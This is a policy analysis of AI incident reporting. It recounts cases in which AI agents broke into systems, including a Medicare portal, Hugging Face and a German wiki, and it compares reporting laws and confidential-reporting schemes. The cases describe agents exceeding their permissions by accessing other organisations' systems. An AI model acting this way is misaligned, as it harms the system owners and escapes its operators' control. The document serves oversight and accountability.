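On 19 June 2026, an AI agent running internally at OpenAI broke into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent tried the Medicare site, which belongs to the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

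News of the breach then took three months to reach the people who needed it:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 |
| From that record to an email to Services Australia | 29 |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier runs. A notification rule could not have shortened the first delay, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to report. The remedy is to monitor agents while they run.

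The 29 days are harder to excuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting has some merit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis lead to premature, unreliable reports. But to protect its server, Services Australia only needed to know which page was affected and how the agent got in. Its staff could still confirm the vulnerability on 15 September, so anyone else who found it in the three months after the breach could have used it.

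OpenAI's email gave useful details of how the model had made the server carry out instructions, and it said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. But OpenAI sent it to an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and did not see the email for almost 36 hours. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

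The email's description of a "security vulnerability" may have made matters worse. Staff spent the following days validating a possible weakness, although the message also said that a model had already used it. Services Australia's public web page, *Report a cyber security system risk*, is for potential weaknesses and directs people to another agency's form to report a cyber-attack. An agent that breaks in without anyone's instructions doesn't clearly fit either channel. OpenAI could have settled the matter with a telephone call.

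The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but the company's later cooperation constructive. It also found that the government's incident processes, designed for malicious activity, were not suited to identifying a novel event like this one. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the response.

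Services Australia could not compel outside organisations to tell it about breaches that affected credentials it had issued, according to its own plans, quoted in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The government has since announced mandatory reporting of AI security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A legal duty would address the 29 days, but it wouldn't ensure that the message reached someone who could act on it.

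Every organisation needs a staffed contact that accepts urgent reports whatever the cause. The sender should state in the first line whether something has already happened, ask for an acknowledgement, and telephone if none arrives within a few hours. C should treat B the same way.

### Sending one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI, the web form described earlier, can send one report to several organisations, but someone still has to decide which ones. Longpre and Appel propose giving this job to an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports in a standard format and send them to the parties concerned, such as data providers and system developers. Longpre and Appel argue that outsiders cannot easily list those parties, because companies often build a model into a product without the public knowing.

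In the hospital's case, C would send the centre one report. The centre would pass the short test to A and to rival developers, and ask A to forward it to A's customers, whom A would not have to name. Longpre and Appel also want developers' reporting programmes to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, so a centre built on the same principle would accept a report about the missing unit.

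They acknowledge that flaws shared by many systems make it riskier to report before a repair. Suppose the centre sends the working text of a malicious letter to 20 companies, and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it before the repair. With the earlier 5 per cent chance that attackers already know, the chance that they know by the end is

1 − 0.95 × 0.98²⁰ ≈ 37%.

In the earlier calculation, a restricted warning was better than secrecy as long as this chance stayed below 41 per cent. With 30 recipients, it would be 48 per cent. In that case, the centre could send most companies a description of the flaw and give the working text only to those that need it to make a repair.

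Some large developers already exchange information under a voluntary agreement, which the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 and have tested among six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A report must concern a vulnerability or other exploitable flaw, a threat to a model, or a capability that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use it only for listed purposes, which include testing models and improving safeguards. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures or examples that would let outsiders judge their size.

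Others want a broader sharing centre for AI, similar to the ones banks use to warn each other about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would improve AI security most. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The argument for sharing is that hostile states threaten AI companies in ways no single company can handle, and that attacks aided by AI reach far beyond those companies. Some of the authors work for AI security firms that could profit from the paper's recommendations, although their disclosure does not list sharing as an example.

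It is less clear that these arrangements would help after an ordinary accident:

| Arrangement | Missing unit | Doctored letter | Agent that marks false emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Probably not | Yes, if it exposes a weakness in a member's model | Possibly, as a dangerous form of autonomy |
| Sharing centre described by Gekker and colleagues | Unclear | Yes | Probably |

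The Frontier Model Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are all attacks, although its definition mentions "intended functionality", and a dosing error is a failure of intended functionality. Neither B nor C could join the Forum in its present form. The Forum recommends voluntary sharing for near misses that are too minor for formal reporting, and according to its slides for a NIST workshop, it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Hospitals therefore have no obvious place to report near misses in either kind of system. The simplest remedy may be for a new sharing centre to hire some safety staff and accept reports of accidents from the start.

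### Objections to wider notice

Contracts often hinder reporting. B's agreement with A may forbid it to publish tests of A's model, and C may have promised to keep details of the assistant confidential. But little of the information in the table of recipients is a trade secret. Other hospitals need a version number and a precaution, and rival developers need a test that doesn't involve B's software. Contracts can protect the rest and still always allow safety warnings. Companies should write that exception before an incident, when neither side knows which of them will want to keep quiet.

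Competition law is less of an obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. It bars rivals from using safety meetings to coordinate prices or product launches. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum designed its exchange to comply with antitrust law, partly by restricting what members may do with the information. The 2014 statement doesn't mention AI accidents, so developers that share accident reports have less explicit reassurance. Its reasoning should also apply to sharing a test for missing units, but an agreement among rivals to hold back their products until everyone has passed the test would need legal review.

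If A has published its model's weights, it may have no list of users to warn. A hospital could be running a modified copy under another name. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that such models create an urgent need for incident reporting that does not depend on developers. It cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Because the models run locally, no developer would have logs of such an attack.

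A can still post a warning wherever people download the model, and the site that hosts it can contact registered users. These warnings will miss anyone who got a copy from a friend. They will also reach attackers, so they should leave out the working attack text. Reporting in the other direction is easier, because a hospital that runs a modified copy can usually find out who made the original.

The remaining worry is that companies will receive too many reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions produce so many that readers miss the serious ones. If all 70 hospitals reported every wrong dose, B would receive about 5,100 reports a year, half of them about missing units. Because the reports about missing units concern a single flaw, B can group them under one case number, send A one notice with the failure rate, and send another only when something important changes, such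 as the first sign of a deliberate deletion.

Grouping reports is risky because a doctored letter that doubles a dose could be mistaken for another case of a missing unit. B's software should check the edit history and the assistant's full input before it adds a report to an existing case. Hospitals also shouldn't wait to report an event until they are sure it is new, since only B can see that five of them had similar unusual events on the same night.

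## Reporting to governments: what must be reported and how fast

In the Medicare case, OpenAI decided for itself when to tell the Australian government and which inbox to use. Laws in three US states and the European Union limit that discretion for AI companies. But most of these laws apply only after somebody has died, been injured or lost a great deal of property, so a company whose agent breaks into another firm's computers may not have to report it to any government.

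### The rules and their deadlines

The main rules as of December 2026 are:

| Rule and start date | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | The same, for models developed or used in New York | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
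| Illinois SB 315 (1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (August 2025; fines from August 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
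| EU AI Act, Article 73 (originally August 2026 or 2027; the Commission proposed a delay) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (11 September 2026) | Makers of products with digital components | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report later | National cyber response team and the EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
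| US federal practices (October 2026, voluntary) | Organisations that train or test AI agents | Control incident | No legal deadline | Federal government |
| White House task force's demand (October 2026) | AI developers | AI incidents, possibly including hacks and jailbreaks | Immediately | Federal government |

The state laws are nearly identical. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, use its definition of an incident. All three apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The 24-hour reports go to the police or another authority suited to the danger.

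The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. Under either law, a company cannot postpone its report by keeping an investigation open. OpenAI took 29 days to email Services Australia after recording the Medicare breach internally. If the breach had been a reportable event, a reasonable-belief deadline would have expired on the third day.

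Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The section on incident reports sets no later date, so developers should assume that it applies from January 2027.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face these penalties. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or up to $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

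### The federal channel

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report a break-in by its own AI agent, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. Congress has passed a reporting law for attacks on critical infrastructure, but it is written for the victims of attacks rather than for AI developers. NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates* explains that the law will require reports of certain cyber incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once CISA's final rule is in place.

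The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA partly fills this gap. Its last three practices, on reporting, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. Before an incident, organisations should set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, rehearse their reporting, and open a channel through which outsiders can report what an agent has done to them. A channel in the other direction, from organisations to affected outsiders, would have been useful to Services Australia.

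Aydogan reports that after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no clear federal duty to do so, so a company that ignored the task force would probably be more likely to anger the government than to be fined.

The voluntary practices could become binding through state law. All three states let a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document if the state has designated it as roughly equivalent to its own requirements or stricter. Once a developer declares that it will follow the federal document, breaking it violates state law. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois accepts only federal rules that also require independent audits.

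### Harm, breaches and near misses

Under the state laws, a critical safety incident is any of these:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
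- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception trigger applies when nobody has been harmed. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. By then the thief could have made any number of copies, so it seems unwise to wait for an injury before requiring a report.

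The AI Act also defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and other developers have signed, goes further and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks in which a model was involved. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code mentions near misses three times and the Act never does. Signatories must consider near misses when identifying risks, for example, but they don't have to report each one to the AI Office.

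Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability when it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, whether or not anyone was harmed. An incident counts as severe, and must also be reported, if it could compromise important data or functions or run malicious code on users' systems. Reporting near misses is voluntary.

### A child's overdose and an agent's break-in

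Three events show how the thresholds differ. In the first, the child receives the 660 milligrams the assistant suggested and becomes seriously ill. In the second, the pharmacist catches the error before the child receives the dose. In the third, an agent under test enters another company's systems but injures nobody.

| Rule | Overdose injures the child | Pharmacist catches it | Agent enters another company's systems |
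|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Probably not reportable | No | No, unless the agent also deceived its developer |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but mostly through medical device law | No | Unclear |
| EU medical device rules | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, if the assistant is a medical device | No | Possibly, by the maker of the software it broke into |
| Federal practices | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, voluntarily |

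The overdose probably falls outside the state laws because the model misread a number and nobody lost control of it. The laws could apply to the version of the assistant that marks slow orders as emergencies. If one of those orders skipped the pharmacist and injured a child, a regulator could reasonably call it a loss of control causing injury. Developer A would then have to report it, but might not know about it, since the state laws put no duty on integrator B or hospital C. The pharmacist or the child's parents could also report the event, because all three states must accept reports from the public. Officials must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

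In the EU, serious harm to a patient is clearly a serious incident. But if the assistant is a medical device, the AI Act's high-risk rules require B to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and leave injuries to the EU's device rules. The device rules give B 15 days to report, or 10 after a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health. They also cover malfunctions that "might have led" to such harm, so B may have to report the dose that the pharmacist caught. US rules for device makers similarly cover malfunctions that would probably cause serious injury if they happened again. Medical safety regulators therefore receive reports of near misses that the newer AI laws leave out.

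Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker of the software the agent exploited would have to report the break-in. An agent acting on nobody's instructions is hard to describe as a malicious actor, so the maker might conclude that nobody had "exploited" the vulnerability in the legal sense. The severe-incident trigger doesn't mention malice, so it would be the safer basis for a report.

The company running the agent may also not be its developer. Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public almost two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Under the state laws, a developer must report incidents involving its models, whoever was running them. This makes sense only if the laboratory has to tell the developer promptly, which a testing contract can require.

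### What officials did about Hugging Face

California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The text of the law supports them. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining trigger is deception, but an agent can escape through a security hole without deceiving anybody. Even if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company, officials would also have had to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent break-out so far has clearly met the threshold in any of the three states.

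*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, considers the omission a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. OpenAI also asked California for a stronger law after the incident, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

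The law's built-in review may not fix this. By January 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The definition of a critical safety incident is not on that list, so the Legislature would have to take it up separately. New York's new office, by contrast, can consider additional reporting requirements when it writes its regulations. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Two other states have already copied California's definition of a critical safety incident.

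In Europe, OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act required a report, because the break-in didn't cause any of the listed harms. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, however, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The investigation need not depend on whether a report was required, because the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can demand information about how they do it.

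OpenAI also filed a European report about a different event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that a developer must be precise about the measures it intends to take. Hennis notes that the Commission didn't say when the report arrived or which article it fell under. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether a deadline applied or whether OpenAI met it.

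### Why safety and cyber reports go to separate authorities

In the EU, a doctored letter that injures a child could lead to three reports. B would tell the medical device authority about the injury. Hospital C might have to tell a national cyber authority about the attack, with a first warning due within 24 hours. If the attacker had also seen patients' records, C would generally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

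*Organisational, political and technical barriers to the integration of safety and cyber-security* (Johnson, 2015) gives reasons why reporting systems for safety and cyber-security incidents remain separate. The two reporting cultures clash, since safety favours openness and security favours secrecy. The reports also go to different organisations. Telecoms regulators have usually received reports of cyber incidents, while transport and energy regulators oversee safety in their own industries.

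Johnson's technical reason concerns how investigators use a report after an accident to find a cause whose absence would have prevented the harm. If the nurse had written the unit, the child would have received the right dose, so requiring a unit should prevent most repeats. A doctored letter can also be such a cause, but removing it offers much less protection, because an attacker at hospital C who can no longer use letters could steal a login, which takes 20 days of work instead of one. The medical authority might close the case once B had blocked the letters, while a cyber authority would want to know who sent them and what that person might try next.

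Johnson warns that separate reporting causes confusion and inconsistency when a cyberattack makes critical infrastructure unsafe. In the hospital's case, the device authority could record a software malfunction while the cyber authority recorded a minor intrusion, and neither would learn that the intrusion had caused the injury. Anyone who added up the two sets of statistics would also count one event twice.

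Requiring every report to carry a shared case number and list the other authorities notified of the same incident would be simpler and less drastic than merging the authorities. A cyber agency has little reason to employ experts on children's doses. With the list, each authority could ask another for what it needs without receiving the whole file. The state laws help a little by allowing officials to forward reports to other agencies, but they don't require it. Reports go first to emergency agencies, a financial regulator and an attorney general, so a medical case or a break-in would usually need forwarding.

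### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI, a research organisation, made seven recommendations in September 2026. Two would widen what developers report by having laws cover both near misses and incidents that occur during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers already state on California's form whether an incident involved internal use, so the location of the Hugging Face break-in was less of an obstacle to reporting it than the lack of casualties. The recommendation on near misses therefore matters more, but lawmakers would have to specify what the event nearly became, because the Hugging Face incident was an actual break-in and counts as a near miss only if the law means a catastrophe.

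GovAI also wants more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, so that a company can find out whose agent entered its systems, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Hospital C, for example, plans to delete the full text of its logs after a month. A developer could report an incident on the fifteenth day, and the log might be gone before an official asked for it.

The remaining recommendations are to investigate sufficiently serious incidents and near misses independently, to trial *safe harbours* (promises not to use a good-faith report against the reporter), and to require developers to plan repairs. Checks would confirm that developers carry out the repairs and share the lessons. Both the state laws and the EU regime are weak on this last point. As GovAI notes, the EU does not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

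Alejandro Ortega's 2025 paper *AI Threats to National Security Can Be Countered Through an Incident Regime* proposes involving the government more closely. A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system and notify a government agency of any incidents after release. The agency would then help change the developer's safety and security procedures. Ortega borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. But the proposed regime covers only deployed systems, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents were still being tested.

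In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase argue for combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from members of the public. This suits the hospital well, since B could be required to report injuries, the pharmacist could report near misses voluntarily, and a parent could report that a child slept for two days.

On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, presented other leaders with a plan to collect AI incident reports from users across borders (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). Governments, businesses and other users would report serious failures, including ones that caused no harm and that no existing law covers. Interested countries would first agree on categories and on what to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports, and decide after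 a trial whether a larger scheme could work. Wong argues that most safety information comes from developers, who don't see everything that happens to their customers. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised further talks among experts but did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

### The case against broad duties

Agencies may receive more reports than they can use. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies* quotes Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, who told a congressional hearing that CISA was already "deluged" with unhelpful information. Hogsett was discussing cyber reports from banks and other companies, but AI agents could make the problem worse. If one run in a million includes a blocked attempt to leave a test environment, a developer that reviews a billion runs will find 1,000 near misses.

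Suppose each of the 70 hospitals that use B's assistant receives five doctored letters a year, half of the letters cause the assistant to get a dose wrong, and pharmacists miss 1 in 10 of those doses. A duty to report only actual overdoses would produce about 120 reports a year, of which 18 would involve attacks. It would miss another 157 attacks because pharmacists caught the doses. A duty to report every wrong dose would capture those too, but the agency would receive almost 5,300 reports a year.

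An agency could get most of the benefit by asking for more detail about some incidents than others. Companies would report individually any serious harm and any new way for an outsider or an agent to get past a safeguard, and send a monthly count of the rest. If the count rose suddenly, the agency could ask for the underlying cases. This works only if somebody at the company looks for new patterns before adding an event to the count. Hogsett's own remedy was a regular feedback loop between CISA and companies that report to it, which would also help the companies learn what to leave out.

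New York amended its RAISE Act because the first version was vague. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It counted a model autonomously doing something no user had requested as a reportable incident if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Her objection was reasonable, since companies could disagree about what shows such a risk. But the amended law adopted California's definition, which is clearer partly because it leaves out most of the events that companies could dispute.

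The federal agencies have a similar difficulty, because their guidance leaves users out of its definition of a control incident, while the NSA (2026), announcing the same guidance, refers to significant actions "outside of the user's intent". If an agent breaks its operator's rules to do what a customer asked, that could be a control incident under one description but not the other. The difference hardly matters in voluntary guidance, but it would matter in a law with penalties.

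A narrower trigger that doesn't depend on an injury could meet this objection. For example, a rule could require developers to report whenever an agent gains access to a computer system that the agent's operator had no permission to enter. Companies would still argue about some cases, such as a public web form, but nobody would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe before reporting. Theft of a frontier model's weights could be another trigger.

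Companies also worry that a report will be used as evidence against them. The Code of Practice addresses this by stating that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". New York lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), also described a provision that would let a developer explain the limits of its knowledge when an unrelated company had modified its model. The final text omits that provision but lets developers amend a report as they learn more.

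None of this stops a victim from suing, and a lawyer could still advise a company to say as little as possible. The criminal risk is smaller because, as Fischer and Presta point out, the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. The investigation that followed OpenAI's European report may make other developers more cautious about volunteering reports. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face break-in from the AI Office, since it was public. Developers have a stronger incentive to stay quiet when the only evidence is in their own logs.

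## Getting candid reports: confidentiality, immunity and incentives

A developer whose own logs hold the only evidence of an incident risks little by staying quiet. Airlines were once in a similar position. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic controller, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

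NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, agreed to pay for it, and NASA has run it since April 1976. In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a similar system for AI agents, but without the legal protection that pilots get.

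### What happens to a pilot's report

CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* recounts how Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, flew through a corner of restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, and Accascina heard permission to enter when the controller had said to stay out. The FAA could have punished the mistake, so Accascina reported it to NASA.

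The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. An analyst first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, with the reporters' names still on them. People who report a crime or an accident therefore get neither confidentiality nor a waiver of penalties, and NASA tells them not to use ASRS.

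For any other report, the analyst can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything that might identify the reporter or anyone else involved. The analysts include retired controllers and mechanics as well as active and retired pilots, and none may work for the FAA or an airline. If a danger is urgent, NASA removes the identifying details and promptly alerts the FAA. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

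The FAA promises not to use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn of the same event in another way, for example from radar. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule. It will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, however, if the pilot:

- broke the rule inadvertently;
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence;
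- has no violation from an FAA enforcement case in the previous five years; and
- reported the event to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot met the deadline. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the FAA noticed the mistake, and a suspension would cost $10,000 in lost pay. Filling in the form is then worth $2,000 to the pilot. If nobody else could have noticed, the waiver is worth nothing, and the pilot's only reason to report is to help others.

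### Fifty years of reports

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA says it now generally gets over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53 per cent of them and air traffic controllers sent 3 per cent. NASA issued 36 alerts that month to organisations that could fix a problem, about one for every 250 reports. The rest are still useful, because NASA publishes the most relevant ones, without names, in a searchable database, and a monthly newsletter quotes some of them.

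NASA credits ASRS with contributing to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars pilots from idle conversation during critical parts of a flight, and to the development of equipment that warns of a possible collision, among other changes. But NASA rightly calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". If a country that would normally expect five fatal crashes in a decade had only two after starting such a system, the drop could be due to luck, which alone would produce two or fewer crashes about one time in eight. Improvements in aircraft and training over the decade could also explain part of it.

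The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. The ACSF, a safety group for charter operators, says in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) that its members' monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. It suggests that the weather, better safety or less willingness to report could each explain the fall. Because reporting to ASRS is voluntary, its database can show that crews mishear a certain instruction, but not how often.

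The share of incidents that get reported can sometimes be measured. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Unlike a misheard instruction, however, a bird strike often leaves a mark on the aircraft.

Participation in other reporting systems can be very uneven. *The Anatomy of Incident Reporting*, a handbook chapter, describes an intensive care unit where nurses filed 621 reports over ten years and doctors filed 77. A shift had up to eight nurses and four doctors, so nurses filed about four times as many reports per post. They also spent more time with patients, which gave them more chances to see errors. If hospital C set up a confidential system for errors involving its dosing assistant, it should expect to learn much more about what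 happens on the ward than about what doctors do with the assistant's suggestions.

The best argument for ASRS is still the missed warning of 1974. A report from the first crew could have reached TWA's pilots within six weeks, but few people would have filed one with an agency that could suspend their licence.

### Protection for sharing cyber threats

A company that warns others about a cyberattack usually has little to confess, but its lawyers may still object because the warning could prompt a lawsuit or an antitrust complaint, and journalists could request a copy from the government. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses these fears. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the act allows the government to collect and distribute information about threats, and companies to share such information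 voluntarily with the government and each other.

Companies that follow the Act's procedures get legal protections. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists limits on liability, an exemption from freedom-of-information requests and a guarantee that sharing does not waive legal privilege. The American Public Power Association also lists protection under antitrust law, and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* mentions limits on how regulators can use the information.

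If an outsider sent hospitals a letter with hidden instructions, integrator B could warn other software companies under these protections. The protections probably would not cover a warning about weights without units, because an ordinary accident is not a cyber threat.

The Act was due to last ten years, and Congress has struggled to renew it:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired |
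| November 2025 | Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | The president signed an extension to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A temporary funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December |
| 8 December 2026 | The House introduced a bill that would fund the government through 19 March and extend the Act again |

Industry groups want the liability protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

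The February extension covered the gaps retroactively, but that was little help to a lawyer who had to decide in October 2025 whether a client could safely share something. The lapses offer a rough test of how much the protections matter. If companies shared about as much that October as in the months before and after, either the protections matter less than their supporters believe or companies counted on a retroactive renewal. A researcher would need to examine both the number of warnings and their content, since an automated feed can send thousands of addresses that nobody uses.

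The Act also gives companies less reason to share than ASRS gives pilots. A pilot must file a report to get the waiver, whereas the Act reduces the legal risk of sharing but doesn't reward it. A company that reads everyone else's warnings and sends none keeps most of the benefit. Economists noticed this free-rider problem in the earlier sharing centres.

### The SAFE proposal

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, published a draft of the proposal for AI agents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August 2026, a week after forming. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters and cites ASRS as a model. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems the month before the draft was published.

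Under the draft, members would report any incident in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without permission;
- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

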